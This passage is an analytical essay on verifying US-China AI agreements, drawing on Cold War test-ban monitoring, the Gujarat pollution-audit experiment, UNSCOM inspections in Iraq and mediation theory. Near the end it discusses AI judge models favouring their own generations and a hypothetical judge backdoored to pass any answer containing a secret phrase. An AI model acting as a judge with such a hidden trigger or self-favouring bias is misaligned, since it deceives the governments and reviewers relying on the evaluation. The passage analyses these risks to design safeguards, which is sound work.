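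AI companies may also resist inspections, since they have at least as much to lose as drug companies did in the 1990s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied at that time against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

### Scientists ahead of their governments

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could adequately verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join it. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists had their first instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan,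 about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. Neither government had agreed to a test ban or official inspections.

The seismologists had no Soviet tests to record, so they measured background noise and how well vibrations travelled through the local rock, which determine how small an explosion a station can detect. In 1987 they also recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes, set off to calibrate the equipment. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing that February, and its authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests.

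The project therefore showed what monitoring could achieve, although it never monitored a Soviet test. It also showed that Moscow would let American scientists work close to one of its most secret sites. In 1988 the two governments ran their own experiment, the Joint Verification Experiment, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes as developing and testing ways to verify the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. It is hard to say how much the scientists' example influenced either government, since relations were already improving.

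Another group had started a decade earlier with official backing. In 1976, following a proposal from neutral Sweden, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide seismic network. Swedish scientists chaired it, and experts from both Cold War blocs took part. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Participants exchanged more detailed data in each trial, and the last ran continuously. When negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they already had a tested design for its monitoring system. That system now has more than 330 facilities.

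The test-ban organisation sends its data and analysis to all its members but leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Because the organisation issues no verdict, a state has none to block, and it cannot easily suppress a recording that many other governments hold.

AI researchers have a harder problem because a new model can make a testing method obsolete in months. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same for the two decades that the experts spent refining their network.

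| Form | What inspectors see | Expertise | Speed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Bases and items named in the treaty | Each country's own officers | Short notice | The host, by refusing entry |
| ABACC | Nuclear material in both countries | Staff from both nuclear industries | Routine visits | Either country can stall a joint finding |
| IAEA | Mostly declared sites, with wider access in some states | Permanent inspectors | Routine visits are quick, disputes take years | The host, or a veto in the Security Council |
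| OPCW challenge inspection | Any site, with unrelated secrets covered | Permanent inspectors | Days | Three-quarters of the council |
| Seismic scientists | Data from agreed stations | Leading researchers | Years to build, then very fast | Governments can withdraw access, but cannot recall shared data |

### What the AI institutes can demand

None of these arrangements exists for AI. The closest equivalents are government testing institutes, some of which already test foreign models. Britain's, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview.

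Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published after a US executive order of June 2026, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has a body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test models are not the people with the power to make decisions about them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the largest group of model testers in the American government. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary arrangements, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluation reports while the government put the executive order into effect. A foreign government would have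 reason to doubt that it was seeing all of CAISI's results.

The order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies can test the models' cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the benchmark is secret. The testing may help Washington learn what American companies have, but it gives Beijing nothing to check. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

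China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has more legal power than CAISI. Its registration system requires developers of large language models to pass security assessments before offering a service. But its authority grew out of controlling online content and data, and it does not specialise in the risks of the most advanced models. The obvious Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions. The network doesn't test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

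| Body | Power to demand a model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None | Tests five companies' models by agreement |
| NNSA (US) | None over private models | Runs classified tests of nuclear risks |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None in statute | Tests models by agreement and publishes many results |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services it registers | Oversees security assessments, with a focus on content and data |
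| CnAISDA (China) | None | Connects institutions, some of which test models |

The European Commission has clearer legal powers over foreign companies. The EU's AI Act allows it to request access to general-purpose models on the European market and to fine developers that refuse, under provisions due to apply from August 2026. The act exempts military and national-security systems, so it would not help with the claims that rival states worry about most.

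The international network of institutes has no inspection powers of its own. China is not a member, which puts the network at a disadvantage compared with the Group of Scientific Experts, which included both rivals from the start.

Asia Society's account of China relies on public documents, so it could miss any secret testing of models by the Chinese military or security services. A secret evaluator could advise its own leaders but would be of little use to a rival that wanted to see the evidence. Asia Society also points out that China's foreign ministry can represent the country abroad but cannot direct the agencies that control AI at home, so its diplomats may be unable to deliver what they promise in talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want both delegations to include senior officials and technical experts, which would help if the officials come from agencies that can give the experts access.

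### Whose standards

Chinese experts have a further objection to leaving the work to existing institutes. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions set most of the standards for judging American companies' models, and that outsiders can't tell how much of an assessment the developer did itself. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), adds that access to these models seems to depend more on geopolitical camps than on safety records.

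Dong acknowledges that Washington has little reason to rely on an open safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify. Dong thinks the usual advice to build trust before cooperating gets the order wrong, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. The proposal is for independent third-party testing that others can repeat. Both countries should help design it, and it should be continuous instead of ending with a single certificate.

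This is close to what the seismologists did, and it seems the most promising point of agreement between Chinese and American experts. But Dong does not say which body would run the tests. Access to the models would also be a problem. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without using it, and people in Washington tend to hear this as a demand for American technology.

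Some researchers from the two countries already know each other. CISS and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). But talking is easier than putting instruments next to a test site, as the 1986 project did. The closest AI equivalent would be a joint test of a model whose weights are already public.

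### Companies, the United Nations and neutral states

Private evaluators such as METR have the technical skill and can work quickly. Their access depends on their home government and on contracts with the developers, who decide what to supply. The US Commerce Department has used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society. A similar order could remove a Chinese tester from a private evaluation overnight. A private report can still give a rival a lead to follow up, especially when it includes enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

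The United Nations has the widest membership but no inspectors for AI. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part, and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The same UN resolution created a scientific panel to assess existing research, but neither body can demand access to a model. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) explains that the two rivals also disagree about how much authority the UN should have. China favours the UN and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, while the Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for multilateral governance.

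*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that could grow out of the network of institutes, with powers to monitor and inspect. According to the paper, China would probably stay out because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger at chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. An agency of American allies could set common standards for its members, but it would know no more about secret Chinese models than its members' intelligence services do.

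*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a broader body that would certify compliance through hardware in the chips and carry out audits when someone disputed the result. A state that kept breaking the rules would lose its certificate, and then its access to shared computing. For most countries, this is a more effective threat than a Security Council resolution. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which have their own large supplies of computing.

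A neutral or middle-sized state could host a test facility, supply some of its staff, or carry messages between the rivals. Singapore has helped lead joint tests of AI agents, and Sweden's role in the seismic group shows that a small country can organise technical work that larger powers don't trust each other to lead. But a neutral host would probably need American or Chinese chips and engineers, and it could not force either power to submit its best model for testing.

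### A secretariat run by both powers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for a joint body. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other states might join later. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, check how owners used them and review training. The council would appoint the body's director-general for four years, and any council member could veto its decisions.

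Any developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it beforehand and show the staff its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the site, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began. They could not take away data or storage devices.

Either inspector could therefore stop the other country's training run. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, so a veto that errs towards stopping runs suits their purpose. In a more modest agreement, the veto would be a nuisance, because an American inspector could delay a harmless Chinese medical model to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The draft lets the technical body exempt medical and other safe work, but either government could veto the exemption.

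The same rule has the opposite effect on challenge inspections. The council has to approve them, and its decisions to act require consensus. On a plain reading, China and the United States could each block inspections of their own suspected sites. The OPCW's rule is stronger because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. A US-China body with only two council members could achieve something similar by giving each member an automatic right to a few inspections a year. The draft leaves room for each power to keep verifying the other independently, which makes the veto less damaging.

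It would also have to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The technical body could act faster than most international organisations, since its director-general could change some technical limits immediately for 30 days if delay would create a security risk.

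### Matching the body to the claim

Reciprocal inspection suits claims about the number of chips at a declared site, because counting requires access more than unusual expertise and each government can trust its own inspectors' count. An international body could count chips for other countries, whose governments might not accept American or Chinese inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels here between chips and nuclear material, which inspectors can also count.

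Almost any competent tester could check a claim that a model can do something. A private evaluator or a national institute could run the test, as long as the rival state chose the task and could watch or repeat the test.

Checking a claim that a particular model cannot do something requires a joint facility with testers from both countries. Each country's testers will have their own ideas about how to get the model's best performance, and they won't be satisfied that it lacks the capability until they have tried them. The facility should give both governments the same evidence and let each reach its own conclusion, as the test-ban organisation does. If the governments had to agree on a verdict, the inspected state could block an unfavourable one.

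An inspectorate can do little to check a country's claim that it has no better model hidden elsewhere. Intelligence agencies would have to find the suspicious site, and a right to demand an inspection would then help only if the accusing country dared to use it. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. New START's last years support this, because the United States had to rely on its own monitoring when Russia closed its bases to inspectors.

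Joint testing of methods is the best place to begin, because it requires the least political agreement and both governments would need the results whichever body they eventually chose to do the checking. They would have to move much faster than the seismologists, who had twenty years.

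## Verifiers with a stake in the result

People who test models or count chips usually have a stake in the result. A diplomat who has spent two years on an agreement wants it to survive, and an American tester may want America to come out ahead. A private testing laboratory wants the developer to hire it again. An intelligence officer on an inspection team wants to learn the site's secrets.

A verifier who hopes for a deal or another contract is too ready to report compliance. National loyalty can bias a report either way, depending on whose system it concerns. An intelligence officer may report quite accurately on compliance, but the inspected state has good reason to keep intelligence officers out.

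### What a biased report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has complied with a limit. It relies on a verifier who badly wants the agreement to last, and who reports "compliant" 95 per cent of the time when the rival has complied and 60 per cent of the time when it has not. After a report of compliance, the government should put the chance of compliance at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61 per cent, so it has learned little.

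The same verifier reports a violation 40 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. A report of a violation therefore raises the chance of a violation to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. The same report from a neutral verifier who is right nine times in ten would raise it only slightly higher, to 90 per cent. The table adds a hostile verifier, whose bias is the mirror image of the eager one's.

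| Verifier | Chance of compliance after a report of compliance | Chance of a violation after a report of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Eager for a deal | 61% | 89% |
| Neutral, right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Hostile to the inspected state | 89% | 61% |
| Eager or hostile, with equal probability | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The eager verifier is still poor at detecting violations, missing 60 per cent of them. But a government that knows about the bias can allow for it. If the government can't tell which way the verifier is biased, it can learn little from either report.

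A biased adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one, as the political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival has complied, and will leave the agreement only if it comes to think a violation more than 60 per cent likely. An alarm from the neutral verifier raises its estimate of the chance of a violation to 50 per cent. The government would stay whatever this verifier reported, so it has no reason to consult it. Suppose instead that a verifier who supports the agreement catches only 40 per cent of violations, but raises a false alarm in just 2 per cent of cases where the rival has complied. An alarm from this verifier raises the estimate to 69 per cent, and the government leaves.

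Myers (1998) applies the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She thinks such unexpected warnings matter most to leaders who will be held accountable for their mistakes.

### Setting one biased verifier against another

A government could consult both the eager verifier and the hostile one. If their errors are independent, they agree 41 per cent of the time, and the government can then be 93 per cent sure that they are right. But in 57 per cent of cases the eager verifier reports compliance and the hostile one reports a violation, as their biases would predict, and the government learns nothing. One good neutral verifier would be better than these two. The argument for using opposed verifiers is that they may search harder and can challenge each other's evidence.

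*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single neutral investigator may not search hard enough. Suppose the government can't see how hard investigators work, so it rewards them only when their findings change its policy. Searches for evidence of compliance and for evidence of a violation each succeed half the time. Evidence on one side changes the policy, but evidence on both sides cancels out. An investigator who searches on one side therefore changes the policy half the time. Searching on the other side as well doesn't improve those odds, because the second search is as likely to cancel the first finding as to produce the only one, so no reward, however large, would make it worthwhile.

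If the government instead hires two advocates and pays each when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time, by finding something while the other finds nothing. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. In a joint test of a Chinese model, the American team would look for ways to make the model succeed at a banned task. The Chinese team would look for flaws in any success the Americans claimed, such as a hint hidden in the instructions.

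*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that when nobody can check experts' opinions, a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Hearing each expert once does not reveal the whole truth, but letting them rebut each other may. If Washington asked a British institute to confirm an American institute's reassurances, the British testers might catch an honest mistake. But their confirmation would do little to convince Beijing, which would expect them to share the Americans' bias.

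Opposition between verifiers doesn't always make them search more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, model experts who pay for their own investigations and can hide what they find. In their model, each expert investigates less when the other investigates more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, find that a leader may do better to drop a friendly adviser, because a better-informed but more biased one is sometimes more truthful when consulted alone. A government has a similar problem when its own institute knows much less about a model than the developer does.

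Unequal access is a more serious problem for AI. A hostile tester who sees only what the developer chooses to show has little to search. Rivals may also want the same answer. If neither military wants limits on its AI, each may accept the other's weak evidence to avoid scrutiny of its own systems.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Experimental evidence about verifiers who want repeat business comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required its more polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their smoke and waste water three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile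 plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these terms for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

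Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the independent readings. The auditors apparently wanted the plants to appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

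The new terms made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping a few extreme readings reduces this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the fall as 28 per cent. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

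Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive had its own effect. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. AI developers would have less reason to change their behaviour if no government was prepared to act on an evaluator's findings.

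### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest.

Iraq first hid part of its arsenal. In the summer of 1991, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, Saddam Hussein ordered his officials to destroy the weapons, but they kept no records that could prove the destruction to the inspectors. His later claim to have no such weapons was largely true, but he had destroyed the best evidence for it.

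Further admissions did not help. In 1995, the year Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq revealed much more about its biological weapons, and inspectors and American officials concluded that it was hiding still more. The blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes Gudrun Harrer's argument that Iraq ruined its credibility by nearly always admitting only what inspectors would have found anyway. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that new revelations made other states less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place, and that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, adds that Saddam conceded less over time because he came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

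Saddam may also have wanted to leave some doubt. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that he hoped to rebuild some of his capability once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. Proving that he had nothing would have reassured the United States but might have encouraged Iran. But Braut-Hegghammer's explanation doesn't require a bluff, because a government that had lied and destroyed its records would have struggled to prove it had disarmed even if that had been its only aim.

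UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its equipment and expertise. It monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras, and from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages were useful to American military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to his sources, the United States did not tell either of UNSCOM's chairmen, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia, about the interception, though the CIA informed their American deputy.

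UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation to listen to the Iraqi units that were hiding material from inspectors. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained scanners for it from Israeli intelligence. Ritter told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that operators sent the coded signals by satellite to Bahrain, where the CIA deciphered them. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. UNSCOM needed this help to find out what Iraq was hiding, but could not control how Washington used the remaining material.

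Ekeus doubted the report about hidden antennas because, he said, Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman as saying that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed coded transmissions, and British intelligence intercepted the agent's message to Tehran.

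Vest and Madsen (1999) blamed the revelations for the end of UNSCOM, and claimed that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies. The timing suggests that the revelations were not the only cause, since the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let them return. But the revelations did give Iraq evidence for its years of complaints about spies. A UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in December 1999.

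The new commission's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the commission, said the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

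Clean inspections do little to persuade someone who is already nearly certain. Suppose an American official was 95 per cent sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors found nothing, the official's confidence should have fallen only to 92 per cent. An official who started at 50 per cent would have dropped to about 38. Iraq's record of concealment made its guilt seem more likely and gave officials a way to explain why inspectors had found nothing.

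Some officials may not have cared much whether Iraq had the weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and the other that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second camp is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

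### Developers and the people who test their models

AI developers report on their own systems more often than outsiders test them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A figure like this would matter to any treaty that limited how much AI research a country could automate. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

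It is hard to know whether Anthropic would want the figure to be high or low. A high number may impress investors, but it also supports the company's argument that the industry should slow down, and it might attract regulators. A rival government would therefore be relying on a verifier that could be biased in either direction. The rise since February is probably more informative than the figure itself, provided the same model rated the work in both months.

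Outside evaluators may depend on developers for money. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch AI's first paper on the test, in November 2024, did not mention this arrangement. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced a record score. The arrangement doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers needed to know about it to judge the result.

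Evaluators also depend on developers for access, even when developers don't pay them. METR could not have tested GPT-5.6 Sol as it did without the special version and the unedited reasoning that OpenAI supplied. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer might get less access or less time with the next model. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would not remove that pressure.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could examine models the company uses only internally, and might notice problems during training that a pre-release test would miss. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may start to see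 things as the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because better incentives made the same audit firms more truthful.

The value of these pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they may publish without the company's permission. The pledges would do little to reassure Beijing if all the evaluators were American. A Chinese evaluator inside an American laboratory would be more convincing to Beijing, but American officials would worry that the evaluator was also gathering other intelligence, as the United States did through UNSCOM's weapons inspections in Iraq.

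National institutes have a stake in their country's success. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The US commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, but Beijing would expect findings like these from an American agency. Beijing would have more reason to believe CAISI if it reported that an American model was unsafe. Such a report might never appear, since officials have reportedly told CAISI in the past to stop publishing its evaluations.

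### When one party built the judge

If the AI judge in a test comes from a company in one of the rival states, the other state has reason to suspect it even if nobody has tampered with it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that some language models rated their own summaries above others that human reviewers considered equally good. A judge might also favour other models from its developer. If a high score means danger, this could make the developer's model look more dangerous, so the bias would not necessarily serve its country's interests.

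Each government could supply a judge and send any disagreements to human reviewers. This works best for ordinary bias, because the two judges will probably make different mistakes. The reviewers should also grade a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, since both may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

Deliberate tampering is harder to catch. Suppose one side has built its judge to pass any answer that contains a secret phrase, and uses the phrase in only two of 500 answers. Reviewers who check a random fifth of the answers have a 36 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two. Two wrong verdicts hardly matter if the answers are ordinary, but they matter a great deal if those answers are the only successful attacks in the test. The reviewers should read every answer that could change the overall result, and a random sample of the rest.

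A government could also insist on a judge whose weights are public, so that both sides could test it beforehand. This would help, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger by inspecting a large model's weights.

### Which remedies would carry over

Pooled funding would give evaluators less reason to please clients in the hope of repeat business. The two governments could pay into the fund equally and several years ahead, so that neither could punish an unwelcome report by withholding money. They would also have to require developers to give every evaluator the same model version, tools and testing time. Otherwise, developers could still reward lenient evaluators with better access.

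Random assignment is harder to arrange. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms to choose from, but few organisations can test the most advanced models, and the best known are mostly American or British. Drawing one at random would not reassure the Chinese government. The governments could instead draw one team at random from an American list and one from a Chinese list. Each team's bias would be easy to predict, and the developer could not choose its testers.

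Back-checks look more promising, although they are less conclusive for AI than for pollution. When an engineering college found three times as much pollution as the auditor, somebody had clearly made a mistake or lied. A second team that gets a model to complete a supposedly impossible attack also exposes a mistake, but a second failure doesn't show that the first team was right. Back-checks would also require the developer to keep a sealed copy of the exact version tested. An AI agreement might involve only a dozen important tests a year, so the governments could repeat all of them.

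Accuracy pay could be a prize for any tester who showed that a model could do something its developer had said it could not. The prize would attract people who wanted the claim to be false. Their bias would be useful because they would have to demonstrate the attack in front of both sides to collect. Chinese testers might value the result more than the money, so an American developer should expect them to try hard even without a prize.

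Mixed teams make it harder for one country's staff to falsify a result, but they don't prevent spying. UNSCOM's inspectors came from many countries, but it depended on American technicians to build and maintain its camera system. UN employees would have been less beholden to a single government, though a person with the necessary skills may have spent years working for one. In AI inspections, both sides should examine every machine the inspectors bring, and no single country should supply and maintain the equipment.

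Published methods let outsiders repeat a test and see whether the testers chose an easy one. If the tasks must stay secret during the test, the testers can commit to them cryptographically and publish them afterwards. They should also publish their contracts, including who paid and who could delay or edit the report. The published design of a monitoring device should be detailed enough for the host's engineers to check the device against it. If Gellman's sources were right about the relays in Iraq, the Iraqis had access to the equipment for years but, without such a design, did not find the antennas.

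## What mediators can add

A verifier examines the evidence for a claim and has to report what it finds. A mediator carries messages between negotiators and may add information of its own, but it cannot impose a settlement. It also decides what to pass on and when, and it may be most useful when it withholds much of what it has heard.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) cites data showing that third parties mediated 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those from 1990 onwards. Some mediators also offer aid or threaten punishment. No third country could aid or punish the United States or China much, so a mediator between them would have to rely on information.

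### Why negotiators may ignore a peacemaker

In the earlier bargaining example, B offers 0.3, which a strong A rejects, so the two fight half the time. An offer of 0.6 would always prevent a fight. If B trusted a mediator whose own intelligence about A was right 80 per cent of the time, it would offer 0.6 when the mediator said A was strong and 0.3 when the mediator said A was weak. They would then fight only when the mediator mistook a strong A for a weak one, which would happen 10 per cent of the time.

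Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) explains why B may not trust the mediator. Suppose the mediator cares only about preventing conflict, and its intelligence suggests that A is weak. If it says this to B, B makes the low offer, and there is a 20 per cent chance that A is really strong and fights. If it tells B that A is strong, B makes the high offer and nobody fights. The mediator will therefore say that A is strong whatever it believes. B can work this out, so it ignores the mediator and goes back to the low offer.

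A mediator that wants B to do well has a reason to be honest. When its intelligence suggests that A is weak, saying so raises B's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.60, at a 20 per cent risk of conflict. If the mediator cares enough about B's payoff to accept that risk, it will say "weak" when it believes A is weak, so B can believe it when it says "strong". Kydd also finds that a mediator can be too biased to be useful. If it is so keen to protect B's share that it would advise B to stand firm when B would rather concede, B has no reason to believe it.

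Calvert's biased adviser is useful when its advice goes against its known bias, but Kydd's mediator is useful because its bias gives it a reason to tell the truth.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig admitted sympathising with the British, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided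 with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

Good mediators of this kind are rare, because a country that is close to one side usually knows less about the other. Haig could judge British resolve well because he had worked with British officials for years, but that history made him useless to Argentina.

### Replies to Kydd

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam were more pessimistic than Kydd. They argued in 2003 that mediators may not be credible at all, since anyone who wants to stop a war has a motive to distort the truth. Robert Rauchhaus was more optimistic about impartial mediators in 2006. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), Fey and Ramsay summarise his model as showing that an impartial mediator with its own information can improve the outcome, depending on what the parties already believe and want. Rauchhaus also defines bias and impartiality differently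 from Kydd, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

A mediator may also want a reputation for honesty. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* examines a different task, persuading two parties that they can trust each other. In a single encounter, a mediator fails at this if it wants only cooperation or is biased towards one side. It needs a moderate position on the issue and must not be too averse to conflict. But a mediator that wants to preserve a reputation for honesty can succeed despite some bias or indifference. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds that democracies suffer more for deceiving the parties, because their news media are more likely to expose the deception. A small state that often mediates therefore has more to lose from lying than a great power that mediates once.

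### What the record suggests about bias and knowledge

In 2008, Burcu Savun estimated how much a mediator's knowledge matters. She measured that knowledge by the mediator's diplomatic presence in the disputing countries, its trade with them and its alliances. Fey and Ramsay report her estimates of how likely a country is to mediate, and how likely mediation is to succeed, at each level of knowledge.

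| Mediator's information | Chance of mediating | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

The differences are large, but embassies, trade and alliances give a country favours to offer or withdraw as well as information. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) similarly finds that mediators' diplomatic knowledge of the parties matters significantly for peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

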